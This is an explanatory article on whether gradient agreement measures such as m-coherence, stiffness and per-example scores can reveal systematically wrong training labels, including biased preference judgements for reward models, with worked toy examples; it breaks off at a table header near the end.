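# Can Gradient Geometry Reveal Which Supervision Signals Are Systematically Wrong?

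## Wrong labels and the gradients they produce

Supervised machine learning fits a model to labeled examples, such as a photograph labeled "coat", a comment marked "toxic", or two answers with a person's choice between them. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) puts the share of wrong labels in real-world datasets at between 8.0% and 38.5%. Checking every label by hand is expensive, so researchers look for signs of wrong labels in the training process. One place they look is the gradient, the vector a training algorithm uses to update the model after an example.

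A company might train a chatbot on human comparisons, in which annotators read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Some annotators occasionally misread an answer or click the wrong button. Others nearly always pick the longer answer, whatever it contains. Both groups produce wrong labels. Can the company use the trained model's gradients to identify which judgements to distrust?

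Annotators do tend to prefer longer answers. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) analysed 30,847 judgements by 227 annotators from a public collection called MultiPref. When one answer had at least one and a half times as many words as the other, annotators chose the longer one about 73% of the time. In the same paper, a small language model's answers grew from about 289 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 385 after training on these judgements. A large part of the difficulty in identifying wrong labels is that some of this preference for length may be sound, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

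### How a step on one example changes the loss on another

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss measures how badly the model's output on an example fits the label. The *per-example gradient* lists how fast the loss on one example rises as each parameter increases. Moving the parameters slightly against this gradient lowers that loss. Gradient descent repeats this move, usually with the average gradient of a small batch of examples, and the step size sets how far each move goes.

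All examples share the same parameters, so a step on one of them also changes the loss on the others. Write gᵢ and gⱼ for the gradients of examples i and j, and η for the step size. Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, show that a small step on example i has this effect:

change in the loss on j ≈ −η (gᵢ · gⱼ)

The dot product gᵢ · gⱼ multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. It is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they oppose each other. The rule holds because the loss on j is approximately a plane with slope gⱼ close to the current parameters, and the step moves the parameters by −ηgᵢ. The error in this approximation shrinks with the square of the step size. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020)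 derives the same formula to work out which training examples shape a given prediction. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978.

A toy reward model illustrates the rule. A reward model scores answers so that further training can favour those with high scores. This one has two parameters, a weight on accuracy and a weight on length, and both start at zero. Its loss on a judgement is ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. At the start, the gradient of this loss is minus one half of the difference in accuracy and length between the two answers, again taken as chosen minus rejected.

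| Judgement | Chosen minus rejected (accuracy, length) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| A: careful, answers equally long | (2, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| B: careful, better answer also longer | (2, 2) | (−1, −1) |
| C: a slip, answers equally long | (−2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| D: length habit, longer answer is worse | (−1, 2) | (0.5, −1) |

A step of size 0.1 on judgement A moves the parameters from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0). The dot product of the gradients for A and B is (−1)(−1) + (0)(−1) = 1, so the loss on B should fall by about 0.1. It actually falls by 0.095. For the slip C, the dot product is −1, and the loss rises by 0.105, compared with a predicted 0.1. For D, the dot product is −0.5, and the loss rises by 0.051, compared with a predicted 0.05.

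So far both bad judgements stand out, because training on a careful judgement makes the model fit them worse. A step on B still conflicts with the slip, but the dot product of B and D is (−1)(0.5) + (−1)(−1) = 0.5, so the loss on D falls. Length and quality happened to go together in B, so training on this correct judgement pushed the model towards the length habit. Other judgements made from the same habit would also agree with D, so consistent errors can look correct.

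### Memorization and the random-label experiment

Two parameters cannot fit all four judgements, because A and C contradict each other. A large network can fit all its training labels as long as the inputs differ. Researchers once hoped that other factors, usually the network's design or regularization (techniques that restrain a model during training), would stop it from fitting nonsense.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether standard networks can fit random labels. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one and left the training settings unchanged. Without regularization, an Inception network of about 1.6 million parameters reached 100% training accuracy with either true or random labels. On new images, it scored 85.75% after training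 on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, about what random guessing gives. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand categories, a network reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million random labels. Regularization did not reliably prevent networks from fitting random labels. With a penalty on large parameters, an older network called AlexNet failed to fit them, but the Inception network still did.

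In another experiment, they randomized only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, right or wrong, but their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had evidently learned the remaining signal and memorized the noise as well.

The experiment does not show that networks cannot generalize, that is, do well on examples outside the training set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets it as ruling out explanations of generalization that consider only what an architecture can fit. A network that has fitted every label has almost no loss on right and wrong labels alike, so its final training loss is a poor guide to which labels are wrong. Any useful difference between them has to come from how the network learned to fit them.

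Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, propose such a difference. Gradient descent moves along the average gradient, so when the gradients of many examples share a component, their contributions add up and the parameters change a lot in that direction. If the gradients have nothing in common, each example contributes only its own small share, and the model fits the examples "case-by-case". *Memorization* here means fitting an example through changes that help few or no others. A measure called m-coherence gives the average number of examples in a sample that a step on one of them helps. If the proposal is right, an annotator's random mistake should produce a gradient that agrees with few others.

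### Kinds of labelling error

Labels can be wrong for reasons other than slips. Song and colleagues describe the standard classification, which sorts errors by what the probability of the given label depends on.

Under *symmetric noise*, the chance of a wrong label depends on neither the image nor its true class, and every wrong label is equally likely. With ten classes and an error rate of 40%, a photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog" with probability 60% and gets each of the nine other labels with probability of about 4.4%. The same probabilities apply to a photograph of a truck.

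Under *class-conditional noise*, the probability of each wrong label depends only on the true class. For example, dogs may be labeled "cat" more often than "fish", but a blurred photo of a dog is as likely to be mislabeled as a sharp one. A table can describe this process, with a row for each true class, a column for each given label and a probability in each cell.

With *instance-dependent noise*, the probability of each wrong label also depends on the input, so a small fluffy dog in bad light can be more likely than other dogs to be labeled a cat. Class-conditional noise is the special case in which every input has the same table of probabilities.

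Chen, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, tested whether the label noise in a real dataset is class-conditional. They used Clothing1M, which holds a million pictures of clothes in 14 classes, with many wrong labels. They trained a network on half of the pictures and had it predict the given labels, right or wrong, of the rest. If the noise were class-conditional, the given label would depend only on the true class and chance, so no predictor could do better than name the most frequent label for each true class. Based on an existing estimate of how often each class receives each label, the lowest possible error rate would then be about 38%. The network's error rate was 16%, which indicates that it had learned when the labels would be wrong. The 38% figure relies on a smaller set of corrected labels, so it could be somewhat off, but it is very unlikely to be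 off by 22 percentage points.

Whether a model can learn the errors matters more here than which of the three types they belong to. A labelling error is *systematic* when it follows a rule that a model could learn from the input, such as "prefer the longer answer". That rule produces instance-dependent noise, but class-conditional noise can also be systematic. If annotators call most huskies "wolf", a network that can recognize a husky can learn to answer "wolf". Instance-dependent noise is not always systematic. For example, annotators may make more mistakes on blurred photographs without favouring any particular wrong answer, in which case a model can learn at most where errors are frequent.

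In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta used simulation to test how labeling errors affect a trained network. They generated 3,000 items with known true labels, corrupted the labels the way a human coder might, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the other 1,000. When the coder made random mistakes, the network scored better against the true labels than against the coder's, because it had not learned the mistakes. When the coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at lower levels of agreement between coders it scored higher against the coder's labels than against the true ones. If the input was only weakly related to the true label, this inflated score could appear even when coders agreed at 0.8 on the kappa scale (agreement beyond chance, with 1 as the maximum), a level that the field widely took as a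 guarantee of quality.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) found similar evidence in more recent work with language models, comparing sets of labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error. In one experiment, a simple classifier trained on flawed labels for science questions became much more accurate than those labels when the errors were random flips, but ended up little better than its teacher when the errors came from a weaker classifier whose behaviour it could reproduce exactly. In another, whole language models were fine-tuned on labels that were wrong for precisely the longest prompts, and they began copying those errors much sooner than they copied the errors of a weaker model. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the damage, which also depends on whether the errors fall where the model already fails. *SIMIT* (2026)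 notes that noise coinciding with the model's own mistakes reinforces them, while noise unrelated to the input leaves the best solution unchanged up to substantial rates.

### Oversight labels

The chatbot company's comparisons are an example of *oversight labels*, judgements that developers use to train an AI system. These labels can come from people, reward models, automatic checkers or weaker AI models, and each source can be systematically wrong in its own way.

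In *Cheems* (2025), which describes the building of Chinese reward models, annotators tended to favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. A reward model trained on such comparisons can spread its annotators' habits widely, because it scores far more answers than people could read. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) discusses reliance on length and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as recurring faults of learned rewards. On school mathematics problems, *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers, while newer ones could overcorrect and penalize them.

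Automatic checkers run tests on a program or compare a final answer with a stored one. They don't make mistakes from fatigue, but a gap in the tests has the same effect every time. For example, a test suite that never tries an empty input can pass a program that crashes on one. Developers can use weaker models to provide labels when people may be unable to judge the system being trained. Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels that a GPT-2-level model produced for language tasks. GPT-4 recovered about half of the performance gap between the weaker model and a GPT-4 trained on true labels. It recovered much less of the gap when predicting human preferences between chatbot answers.

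Asking a second judge can expose some wrong labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels on 10–20% of samples, and if a question has one right answer, each conflict exposes at least one error. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two judges with the same length bias can agree on a wrong label. *TaP* (2025) treats agreement as a sign of reliability, reporting that human annotators agreed with one another on nearly 80% of preference pairs and language models on more than 90%. But *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that annotation error can distort later results even when agreement is high.

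### Measuring how well a score finds wrong labels

A method for finding wrong labels usually gives each label a suspicion score and ranks the labels from most to least suspect. Suppose ten of 100 labels are wrong, and the ranking puts eight of them in the first eight places and the other two in the last two.

A reviewer who checks the first 20 labels finds eight errors. *Precision* is the share of checked labels that are wrong, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. *Recall* is the share of all wrong labels that the check finds, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Garima and colleagues got similar figures on CIFAR-10. They deliberately changed 10% of the labels, and the first 20% of their ranking contained more than 80% of the changed labels, so precision was above 40%.

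Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. Suppose the same ten errors are among 1,000 labels, and the method again catches eight of them while flagging the same fraction of correct labels as before. It now flags 132 correct labels, so precision drops below 6%.

*AUC* (area under the curve) does not require a cut-off. It is the probability that the score ranks a random wrong label as more suspect than a random right one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The list of 100 contains 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of one wrong and one right label. The eight errors at the top rank above all 90 right labels, which gives 720 correctly ordered pairs, and the two at the bottom rank above none. The AUC is 720/900, or 0.80.

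The AUC is respectable even though two errors are at the bottom of the list. If they came from the annotator who always picks the longer answer, a reviewer working down the list would reach them last. If eight such errors were at the bottom and only two slips at the top, the AUC would be 0.20, and the company would find errors sooner by starting from the bottom.

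## Measuring how far gradients agree

A suspicion score built from gradients must measure how well one label's gradient agrees with the others. For two examples, a natural measure is the dot product of their gradients. For a whole set, this extends to the average dot product over all pairs, including each example paired with itself. This average equals ‖ḡ‖², the squared length of the mean gradient ḡ, and it determines how much a gradient descent step helps, since the step −ηḡ lowers the average loss by about η‖ḡ‖².

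The average has no natural scale. Doubling the loss function quadruples it, even though the gradients agree no more than before. As Chatterjee and Zielinski remark, it is hard to tell whether a value such as 17.5 is good or bad.

### The coherence score

Their solution is to compare real training with an imaginary kind in which every example takes its own step. The step −ηgᵢ would lower the loss on example i by about η‖gᵢ‖², so the average reduction would be η times the mean of ‖gᵢ‖². Real gradient descent has to serve all the examples with one shared step and can't beat this figure. The coherence score α is the actual reduction divided by the ideal one:

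α = ‖mean of gᵢ‖² / mean of ‖gᵢ‖²

The step size and any rescaling of the loss cancel out. α is 1 only if all the gradients are identical, and 0 only if they average to zero, which happens when any reduction in loss on some examples is matched by an equal increase on others.

Multiplying α by the number of examples m gives m-coherence. If all m gradients are at right angles and equally long, the shared step achieves 1/m of the ideal reduction, so the m-coherence is 1 and each example's gradient helps reduce only that example's loss. If all m gradients are identical, the m-coherence is m. A sample made of ten perpendicular gradients with five copies of each has an m-coherence of 5. Values below 1 mean that the gradients conflict on balance, as they do for the four judgements from the toy reward model. Those gradients add up to (−0.5, −2), which has a squared length of 4.25, while their separate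 squared lengths add up to 5.25. The m-coherence is therefore 4.25/5.25, or about 0.81.

High readings can come from very slight agreement between pairs. Suppose every gradient consists of a part that all the examples share and an equally long individual part of its own, perpendicular to everything else. If the shared part makes up a fraction f of each gradient's squared length, then

m-coherence = 1 + (m − 1)f

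In this case f is also the cosine between any two of the gradients, which is their dot product after both are scaled to length 1. An m-coherence of 40 in a sample of 50,000 therefore corresponds to a cosine of about 0.0008. Any two of these gradients are almost perpendicular, and their agreement becomes noticeable only when thousands of them are added together.

### A worked example with six features

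Chatterjee and Zielinski illustrate the score with a linear model that has six weights w and predicts w · x for an input x. Its loss is ½(y − w · x)², where y is the label. They compare a "real" dataset, which contains a common pattern, with a "random" one, which does not. The model trains on four examples and is tested on the fifth.

| Example | Input, "real" dataset | Input, "random" dataset | Label |
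|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, −1) | (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, −1, 0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 5 (test) | (0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0) | −1 |

Each of the first five features matters for only one example. The sixth matches the label throughout the "real" dataset and is always zero in the "random" one.

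All weights start at zero, so each example's negative gradient is its label times its input. In the "real" dataset, the four negative gradients are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1). Their mean is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, 0, 1), with a squared length of 5/4. Each of the four has a squared length of 2, so α is 5/8 and the m-coherence is 2.5. The dot products give the same figure, because a step on one example lowers the loss on each of the other three by half as much as it lowers the loss on that example, and 1 + 3 × ½ = 2.5.

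In the "random" dataset, the sixth component is zero. The mean is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, 0, 0), with a squared length of ¼, and each negative gradient has a squared length of 1. So α is ¼ and the m-coherence is 1.

On the "real" dataset, the sixth weight grows four times as fast as each of the first four. After training, the sixth weight is 0.8 and the first four are 0.2 each, so the model fits all the training examples exactly. It predicts −0.8 instead of −1 for the test example, whose loss falls from 0.5 to 0.02. On the "random" dataset, the first four weights all reach 1. The model again fits the training examples exactly, but its prediction for the test example stays at 0 and the loss at 0.5.

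Chatterjee and Zielinski then replace the mean gradient with the component-wise median, which takes the middle value of each component separately. In the "real" dataset, the first component has the values 1, 0, 0 and 0, so its median is 0, as are the medians of the next three. Only the sixth component has a nonzero median. Its weight rises to 1, and the model predicts all five labels perfectly. In the "random" dataset, every median is 0, so the weights never change and the model neither memorizes nor learns anything.

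The median removes anything that too few examples support, which would include the effect of an isolated wrong label. But it also discards the first four features in this example, which are good predictors of their own labels. The median therefore can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct but unusual one.

### Measures made for other purposes

Researchers have devised several other measures of agreement, mostly to answer questions that have nothing to do with wrong labels.

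Fort and colleagues used *stiffness* to diagnose generalization, averaging it over pairs of different examples. Sign stiffness averages the sign of each gradient dot product (+1, 0 or −1), and cosine stiffness averages the cosine. When one example in each pair comes from the training set and the other from held-back data, stiffness directly indicates whether learning carries over to new cases. They also average separately for each pair of classes, which gives a table of how a step on a picture of a shirt, for example, tends to affect pictures of coats. They found the sign version clearer between classes and the cosine version more useful within a class.

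In *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, Sankararaman, De and colleagues (2019) use *gradient confusion* to study training speed. They measure it with a number ζ ≥ 0 such that gᵢ · gⱼ ≥ −ζ for every pair of different examples. They prove that, under certain conditions on the loss, training with one random example at a time quickly reaches a neighbourhood of the minimum, whose size grows with ζ. Only opposing gradients count, so a set of perpendicular gradients has zero confusion, just like a set of identical ones. This is reasonable for studying speed, since perpendicular steps do not undo each other, but it makes the measure unsuitable for detecting memorization, because fitting examples case by case produces perpendicular gradients. The bound also depends on the worst pair, so a single pair can determine the value for a large dataset.

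Yin, Pananjady and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Diversity*, asked how many examples a training step can usefully combine when many computers share the work. Their measure, *gradient diversity*, is the sum of the gradients' squared lengths divided by the squared length of the gradients' sum, which is the reciprocal of m-coherence. Multiplying it by the number of examples gives 1/α, and progress per step grows in proportion to batch size up to roughly this value. If all the gradients are identical, the limit is 1, because a second example adds nothing new. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, applies the measure to a pair of gradients that make up one update.

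The *gradient signal-to-noise ratio* works on one parameter at a time. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, take the mean of a parameter's gradient over all examples, square it and divide by the variance. They use the ratio to predict how much of the improvement from one training step carries over to new data. If every parameter has the same ratio r and there are n training examples, their formula simplifies to

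expected fall in test loss / expected fall in training loss ≈ nr / (nr + 1)

With 1,000 examples, half of the improvement carries over at a ratio of 0.001, and about 91% at a ratio of 0.01. The derivation assumes that training and test gradients follow the same distribution, which stops being true once the model begins to fit its particular training examples. On handwritten digits, the general formula matched direct measurements closely early in training and less closely later.

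The four toy judgements give these values:

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| m-coherence | ‖Σgᵢ‖² / Σ‖gᵢ‖² | 0.81 |
| Sign stiffness | mean sign of gᵢ · gⱼ, for i ≠ j | 0 |
| Cosine stiffness | mean cosine of gᵢ and gⱼ, for i ≠ j | −0.11 |
| Gradient confusion | smallest ζ ≥ 0 with gᵢ · gⱼ ≥ −ζ, for i ≠ j | 1 |
| Gradient diversity | Σ‖gᵢ‖² / ‖Σgᵢ‖² | 1.24 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | (mean)² / variance, per parameter | accuracy 0.02, length 1 |

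The ratio is 50 times as high for length as for accuracy. The careful and the bad judgements largely cancel out on accuracy, while only B and D have any effect on length, and they agree. A high ratio therefore indicates a pattern that several examples share, which may be a bias.

### Scores for single examples

All these measures describe a set of examples, or one parameter across a set. A reviewer looking for wrong labels needs a score for each label. The simplest one compares an example's gradient with the mean gradient of all the others:

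sᵢ = gᵢ · (mean of gⱼ over all j ≠ i)

A step of size η on the other examples lowers the loss on example i by about ηsᵢ. If sᵢ is negative, learning from the others makes label i fit worse. The mean has to leave out example i, because gᵢ · gᵢ is never negative and would make an example with a large gradient look well supported. The calculation takes little compute, since one can add up all the gradients once and subtract each one from the total.

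These scores are closely related to m-coherence, which equals 1 + (m − 1) × (mean of sᵢ) / (mean of ‖gᵢ‖²). Because m-coherence is an average, it can't show which examples are causing a problem. Suppose the fourth label in the "real" dataset is wrong, −1 instead of 1. At the start of training, this lowers the m-coherence from 2.5 to 1, the same value as for the four unrelated examples in the "random" dataset. The single-example scores distinguish the two cases. The wrong label scores −1 and the three correct ones score ⅓ each, whereas every score in the "random" dataset is 0.

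If the fourth label in the "random" dataset is wrong instead, all the scores remain 0. The other examples share no feature with it, so their gradients contain no evidence about its label. If all four labels in the "real" dataset are wrong, every gradient reverses but every dot product stays the same, so the scores are the same as if all the labels were correct.

Among the toy judgements, the slip C has the lowest score, −0.5. The careful judgement A is next at −0.17, and the other careful judgement, B, ties with the length habit D at 0.17. A reviewer who starts with the lowest score finds the slip first, then wastes time on A, which is correct. Counting the tie as half, the AUC is 0.625.

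*Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2025) computes the cosine between an example's negative gradient and the model's current weights, rather than comparing the example with the mean of the others. The method is meant to monitor generalization, and in particular to decide when to stop training, without setting labeled data aside. In theory, if a model can classify its data perfectly, long training aligns the negative gradients with the weights. A consistently low cosine can then indicate a noisy label or learning that benefits only one example. With plain gradient descent, the weights are their starting values plus the sum of all earlier steps, so the score in effect compares an example with what the model has learned so far. If the model has already learned a bias, labels that follow the bias may align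 well.

Hölzl and colleagues also score the whole set by dividing the mean cosine by the excess kurtosis of the cosines plus 1.2. Excess kurtosis measures how much extreme values contribute compared with a bell curve, so the score falls when a few examples have an outsized effect.

*Cumulative Sample Gradient* uses a different kind of gradient, which measures how the loss changes when the input changes, such as when a pixel gets brighter. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, ICLR 2026) accumulates this gradient for each example over training. It proposes the total as a substitute that takes little compute for an established memorization score, which requires training models with and without the example. In the six-feature model, the gradient with respect to the input is the remaining error times the weights, with the sign reversed. It stays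 large as long as the model gets the example wrong, so the total is high for examples that the model learns late. An earlier paper from the same group, *Towards Memorization Estimation* (2025), accumulated the loss itself. Neither total compares one example with another, and both can be high for a correct but difficult example.

Single-example scores can also help audit privacy. *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine, 2025) proposes a score that gives an upper bound on how much information about each training example a language model can contain. An unusual gradient may indicate private information in an example as well as an error.

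### Choices that change the reading

Two teams can measure agreement on the same data and get very different numbers, partly because they may look at different parts of the model. The α of a whole network is the average of its parts' α, weighted by each part's share of the mean squared gradient length. In the toy reward model, the m-coherence is 0.08 for the accuracy weight and 2 for the length weight, a difference that can't be seen in the overall value of 0.81. The same thing happens in large networks. When Chatterjee and Zielinski trained AlexNet on images of pure noise, the m-coherence of the whole network reached 40 in a sample of 50,000, while that of the first layer stayed near 1.

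Many methods use only the last layer, partly because its gradients are easy to compute. In a standard classifier, the last-layer gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the prediction error (the predicted probabilities minus the label). Hölzl and colleagues use this shortcut, and their measurements slowed training only from 1,867 to 1,861 images per second. They say gradients in earlier layers are less stable and would make their estimate worse.

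Using only last-layer gradients makes their agreement easier to interpret, because the dot product of two such gradients is the similarity of the two internal representations times the similarity of the two prediction errors. For example, a network may represent two photographs of huskies in nearly the same way. If one is labeled "dog" and the other "wolf", and the network is undecided between the two labels, the errors point in opposite directions and the gradients conflict. If both are labeled "wolf", the gradients agree.

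Gradient length also affects the scores. Suppose four examples have gradients of 1, 1, 1 and −5 on a single parameter. The large gradient dominates every mean that includes it, so the three agreeing examples each score −1, and the fourth scores −5. If only signs count, each of the three agrees with two others and conflicts with one, for an average of +⅓, and the fourth averages −1. Using signs or cosines prevents one large gradient from distorting the other examples' scores. But it also gives full weight to examples that the model has almost fitted, whose tiny gradients may point anywhere, and a cosine is undefined when a gradient is exactly zero.

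Fitted examples can also lower α. If half the gradients in a sample shrink to zero and the other half agree as much as before, α falls by half. So α may fall during training because the model has fitted more examples, even if the remaining examples conflict no more than before.

M-coherence grows roughly in proportion to sample size, so its values are comparable only between samples of equal size. A value of 40 among 50,000 examples would be about 80 among 100,000. α also tends to be too high in small samples, and it is always exactly 1 for a sample of one. Large samples are practical because computing α requires only two running totals, one of the gradients and one of their squared lengths. Stiffness requires a dot product for every pair of gradients, or about 1.25 billion for 50,000 examples.

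*Batch normalization* causes a more basic problem. This common technique rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance in the current batch, so the loss and gradient for one photograph depend on the others in its batch. In preliminary work, Chatterjee and Zielinski replaced the batch statistics with running averages from earlier batches, but the averages lagged behind when the loss changed quickly, which greatly inflated the coherence. Using running averages also leaves out each example's effect on the losses of the others.

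They switched to measuring the agreement between whole batches and calculating back. For batches of k randomly drawn examples,

α between batches = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each example, so batches agree more than examples do. With batches of 256, an α of 0.001 between examples becomes about 0.2 between batches. Treating the batch figure as agreement between examples would overstate it about 200-fold. On a network without batch normalization, the per-example values calculated from batches were virtually identical to direct measurements. Language models usually normalize each example separately, so they avoid the problem batch normalization causes. The method gives only one score for the whole set, so it can't identify which labels are wrong.

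The size of the gradients is another problem. At four bytes per number, one gradient of a model with a billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes, and the gradients for 100,000 judgements would take up 400 terabytes. A common remedy is to multiply each gradient by a fixed random matrix that compresses it to a few thousand numbers. This preserves dot products on average, with an error that depends on the compressed length. With 4,096 numbers, the typical error in a cosine is about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

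That is far too coarse to measure a cosine of 0.001 between two gradients. Comparing an example with the mean of a large group works better. If each gradient consists of a shared part and an individual part, as in the formula for m-coherence above, averaging removes most of the individual parts. A cosine of 0.001 between pairs then implies a cosine of about √0.001, or 0.032, between one example and the mean of very many others. This is twice the typical error, enough to detect agreement across many examples, but it leaves the score of any single label uncertain.

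## Whether gradient agreement separates learning from memorizing

Gradient agreement can help find wrong labels only if networks fit wrong labels differently from right ones. The main argument that they do is the *coherent gradients hypothesis*. Chatterjee (2020) proposed it in *Coherent Gradients* to explain how a network that can memorize random labels still learns general patterns from real data.

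### From similar examples to general patterns

Chatterjee compares neural networks with decision trees, which sort examples into groups through a series of questions about the input. A tree can fit random labels too, and the reason is no mystery. When similar inputs have the same label, a few questions put them in one group. When they don't, the tree keeps splitting until every example has its own group, and it predicts poorly on new inputs. Chatterjee suggests that gradient descent works in a similar way. The argument has four steps:

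1. Similar examples have similar gradients.
2. Gradient descent adds the gradients up, so the total is strongest in the directions that many examples share.
3. The parameters move in proportion to the total, so they change most in the shared directions.
4. A shared direction depends little on any one example, so what the model learns from it carries over to new data.

Suppose the gradients of 1,000 examples each consist of a shared part and an equally long individual part, and the individual parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to each other. When the gradients are summed, the shared part is 1,000 times as long as any individual part. Leaving out one example shortens the shared part by 0.1% but removes that example's individual part.

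The last step relies on the theory of *stability*. A training method is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the resulting model. With a stable method, the model would be almost the same without any given example, so it should do about as well on new examples as on those it trained on.

*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) offers some support for the idea that only shared directions add up. It examines which groups of examples most influence the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. Outlying examples had an advantage in training when they were displaced in a common direction. The advantage collapsed when displacements of the same size pointed in random directions.

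Extra layers strengthen the effect. Chatterjee and Zielinski replace each weight in their six-feature model with the product of two weights, one in each layer. The gradient for either weight is proportional to the other, so growth in one speeds up growth in the other. The weights for the feature that all the examples share grow faster from the start, and their lead increases exponentially. The m-coherence (the average number of examples that a step on one example helps) rises from 2.5 to almost its maximum of 4, while in the single-layer model it stays at 2.5.

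The starting parameters also matter, because they determine which examples the network treats as similar. In another small network, one hidden unit can use the shared feature and a second cannot. The first unit comes to dominate even if the second's output weight starts 10 or 20 times as high. But if the second unit has a large enough head start, the network memorizes the same data instead, so agreement depends on the current model as well as the data.

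### A bound on the generalization gap

Chatterjee and Zielinski turn the argument into a theorem about the generalization gap, the expected difference between training and test loss. For T steps of gradient descent on m examples,

|gap| ≤ (L²/m) × Σₜ ηₜ Eₜ √(2(1 − αₜ)), where Eₜ = (1 + ηₜ₊₁β)(1 + ηₜ₊₂β) … (1 + η_Tβ)

Here ηₜ is the size of step t, and αₜ is the coherence score just before that step. The score is 1 when all the gradients are identical. L and β are constants that limit how fast the loss and its gradient can change. The bound is lower with more examples, fewer steps or better agreement. Eₜ is largest for the first steps, so agreement early in training affects the bound most.

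The proof compares two copies of a model trained on datasets that differ in one example. The copies move apart whenever training reaches that example, because its gradient differs between them, and later steps can widen the gap. When α is closer to 1, two gradients differ less on average, so the copies stay closer together.

Chatterjee and Zielinski call the bound "extremely loose". The agreement term matters only when α is close to 1, and measured values are tiny. An m-coherence of 40 in a sample of 50,000 corresponds to an α of 0.0008, which lowers the square root from 1.4142 to 1.4136, so the bound is almost the same as it would be with no agreement. The bound supports the argument that more agreement goes with a smaller generalization gap, but it cannot explain the size of any measured gap.

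Although high gradient agreement implies good generalization, low agreement doesn't prove that a model is memorizing. A model can generalize well without much agreement if it trains only briefly or has very many training examples.

### Shuffled labels on handwritten digits

Chatterjee tested the hypothesis on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Chatterjee made four versions of the dataset by shuffling the labels of a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. About a tenth of the shuffled labels were still right by chance, so the 25% version had about 77.5% correct labels. A network with one hidden layer eventually fitted every training label in all the versions.

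The hypothesis implies that the network will learn the correct labels first, because their gradients reinforce one another. The network did learn them first, at close to the speed it reached on clean data, and it learned the wrong labels at close to the speed it reached on fully shuffled data.

Chatterjee also estimated how much each group contributed to the fall in loss at each step. If g is the sum of all the gradients and gₚ the sum for the correctly labeled images, the contribution of the correct labels is

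(g · gₚ) / (g · g)

With 25% or 50% noise, the correct labels contributed more to the gradient at first. After a few steps, the network had fitted them and had little left to learn from them, so the wrong labels supplied most of the gradient for most of the remaining training. With 75% noise, the wrong labels dominated from the start because there were so many of them, even though each had a weak effect.

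As a check, Chatterjee randomly reassigned which images counted as correct and which as wrong, and the crossover disappeared. But the estimates used only 400 examples and 600 of the network's weights, and Chatterjee describes the difference in contribution per example over the first ten steps as only somewhat significant.

### Suppressing directions with little support

The order of learning fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that agreement is the cause. For stronger evidence, Chatterjee modified gradient descent so that, for each parameter, it clips the most extreme gradients at both ends among the 100 examples in a batch. Clipping removes most of the effect of a large gradient that comes from a single example, but keeps most of the effect when many examples have similar gradients.

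When the method clipped at least two values at each end, training accuracy never exceeded the share of correct labels in the dataset. The network could no longer memorize the wrong labels. With heavy clipping, training and test accuracy reached a maximum and then declined. Chatterjee attributes the decline partly to the fact that a clipped step doesn't always reduce the loss.

Zielinski, Krishnan and Chatterjee (2020), in *Explaining Memorization and Generalization*, ran similar experiments with larger image networks, including VGG, Inception and ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Suppressing updates with little common support again reduced overfitting.

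Clipping requires a separate gradient for every example, which takes too much computation on large datasets. Chatterjee and Zielinski therefore split each batch into three micro-batches, averaged the gradients within each and took the median of the three averages for every parameter. A direction that comes from one example is strong in only one micro-batch, so the median filters it out. They compared this method with ordinary averaging by training ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet.

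| Training images | Gap with averaging (points) | Gap with median (points) |
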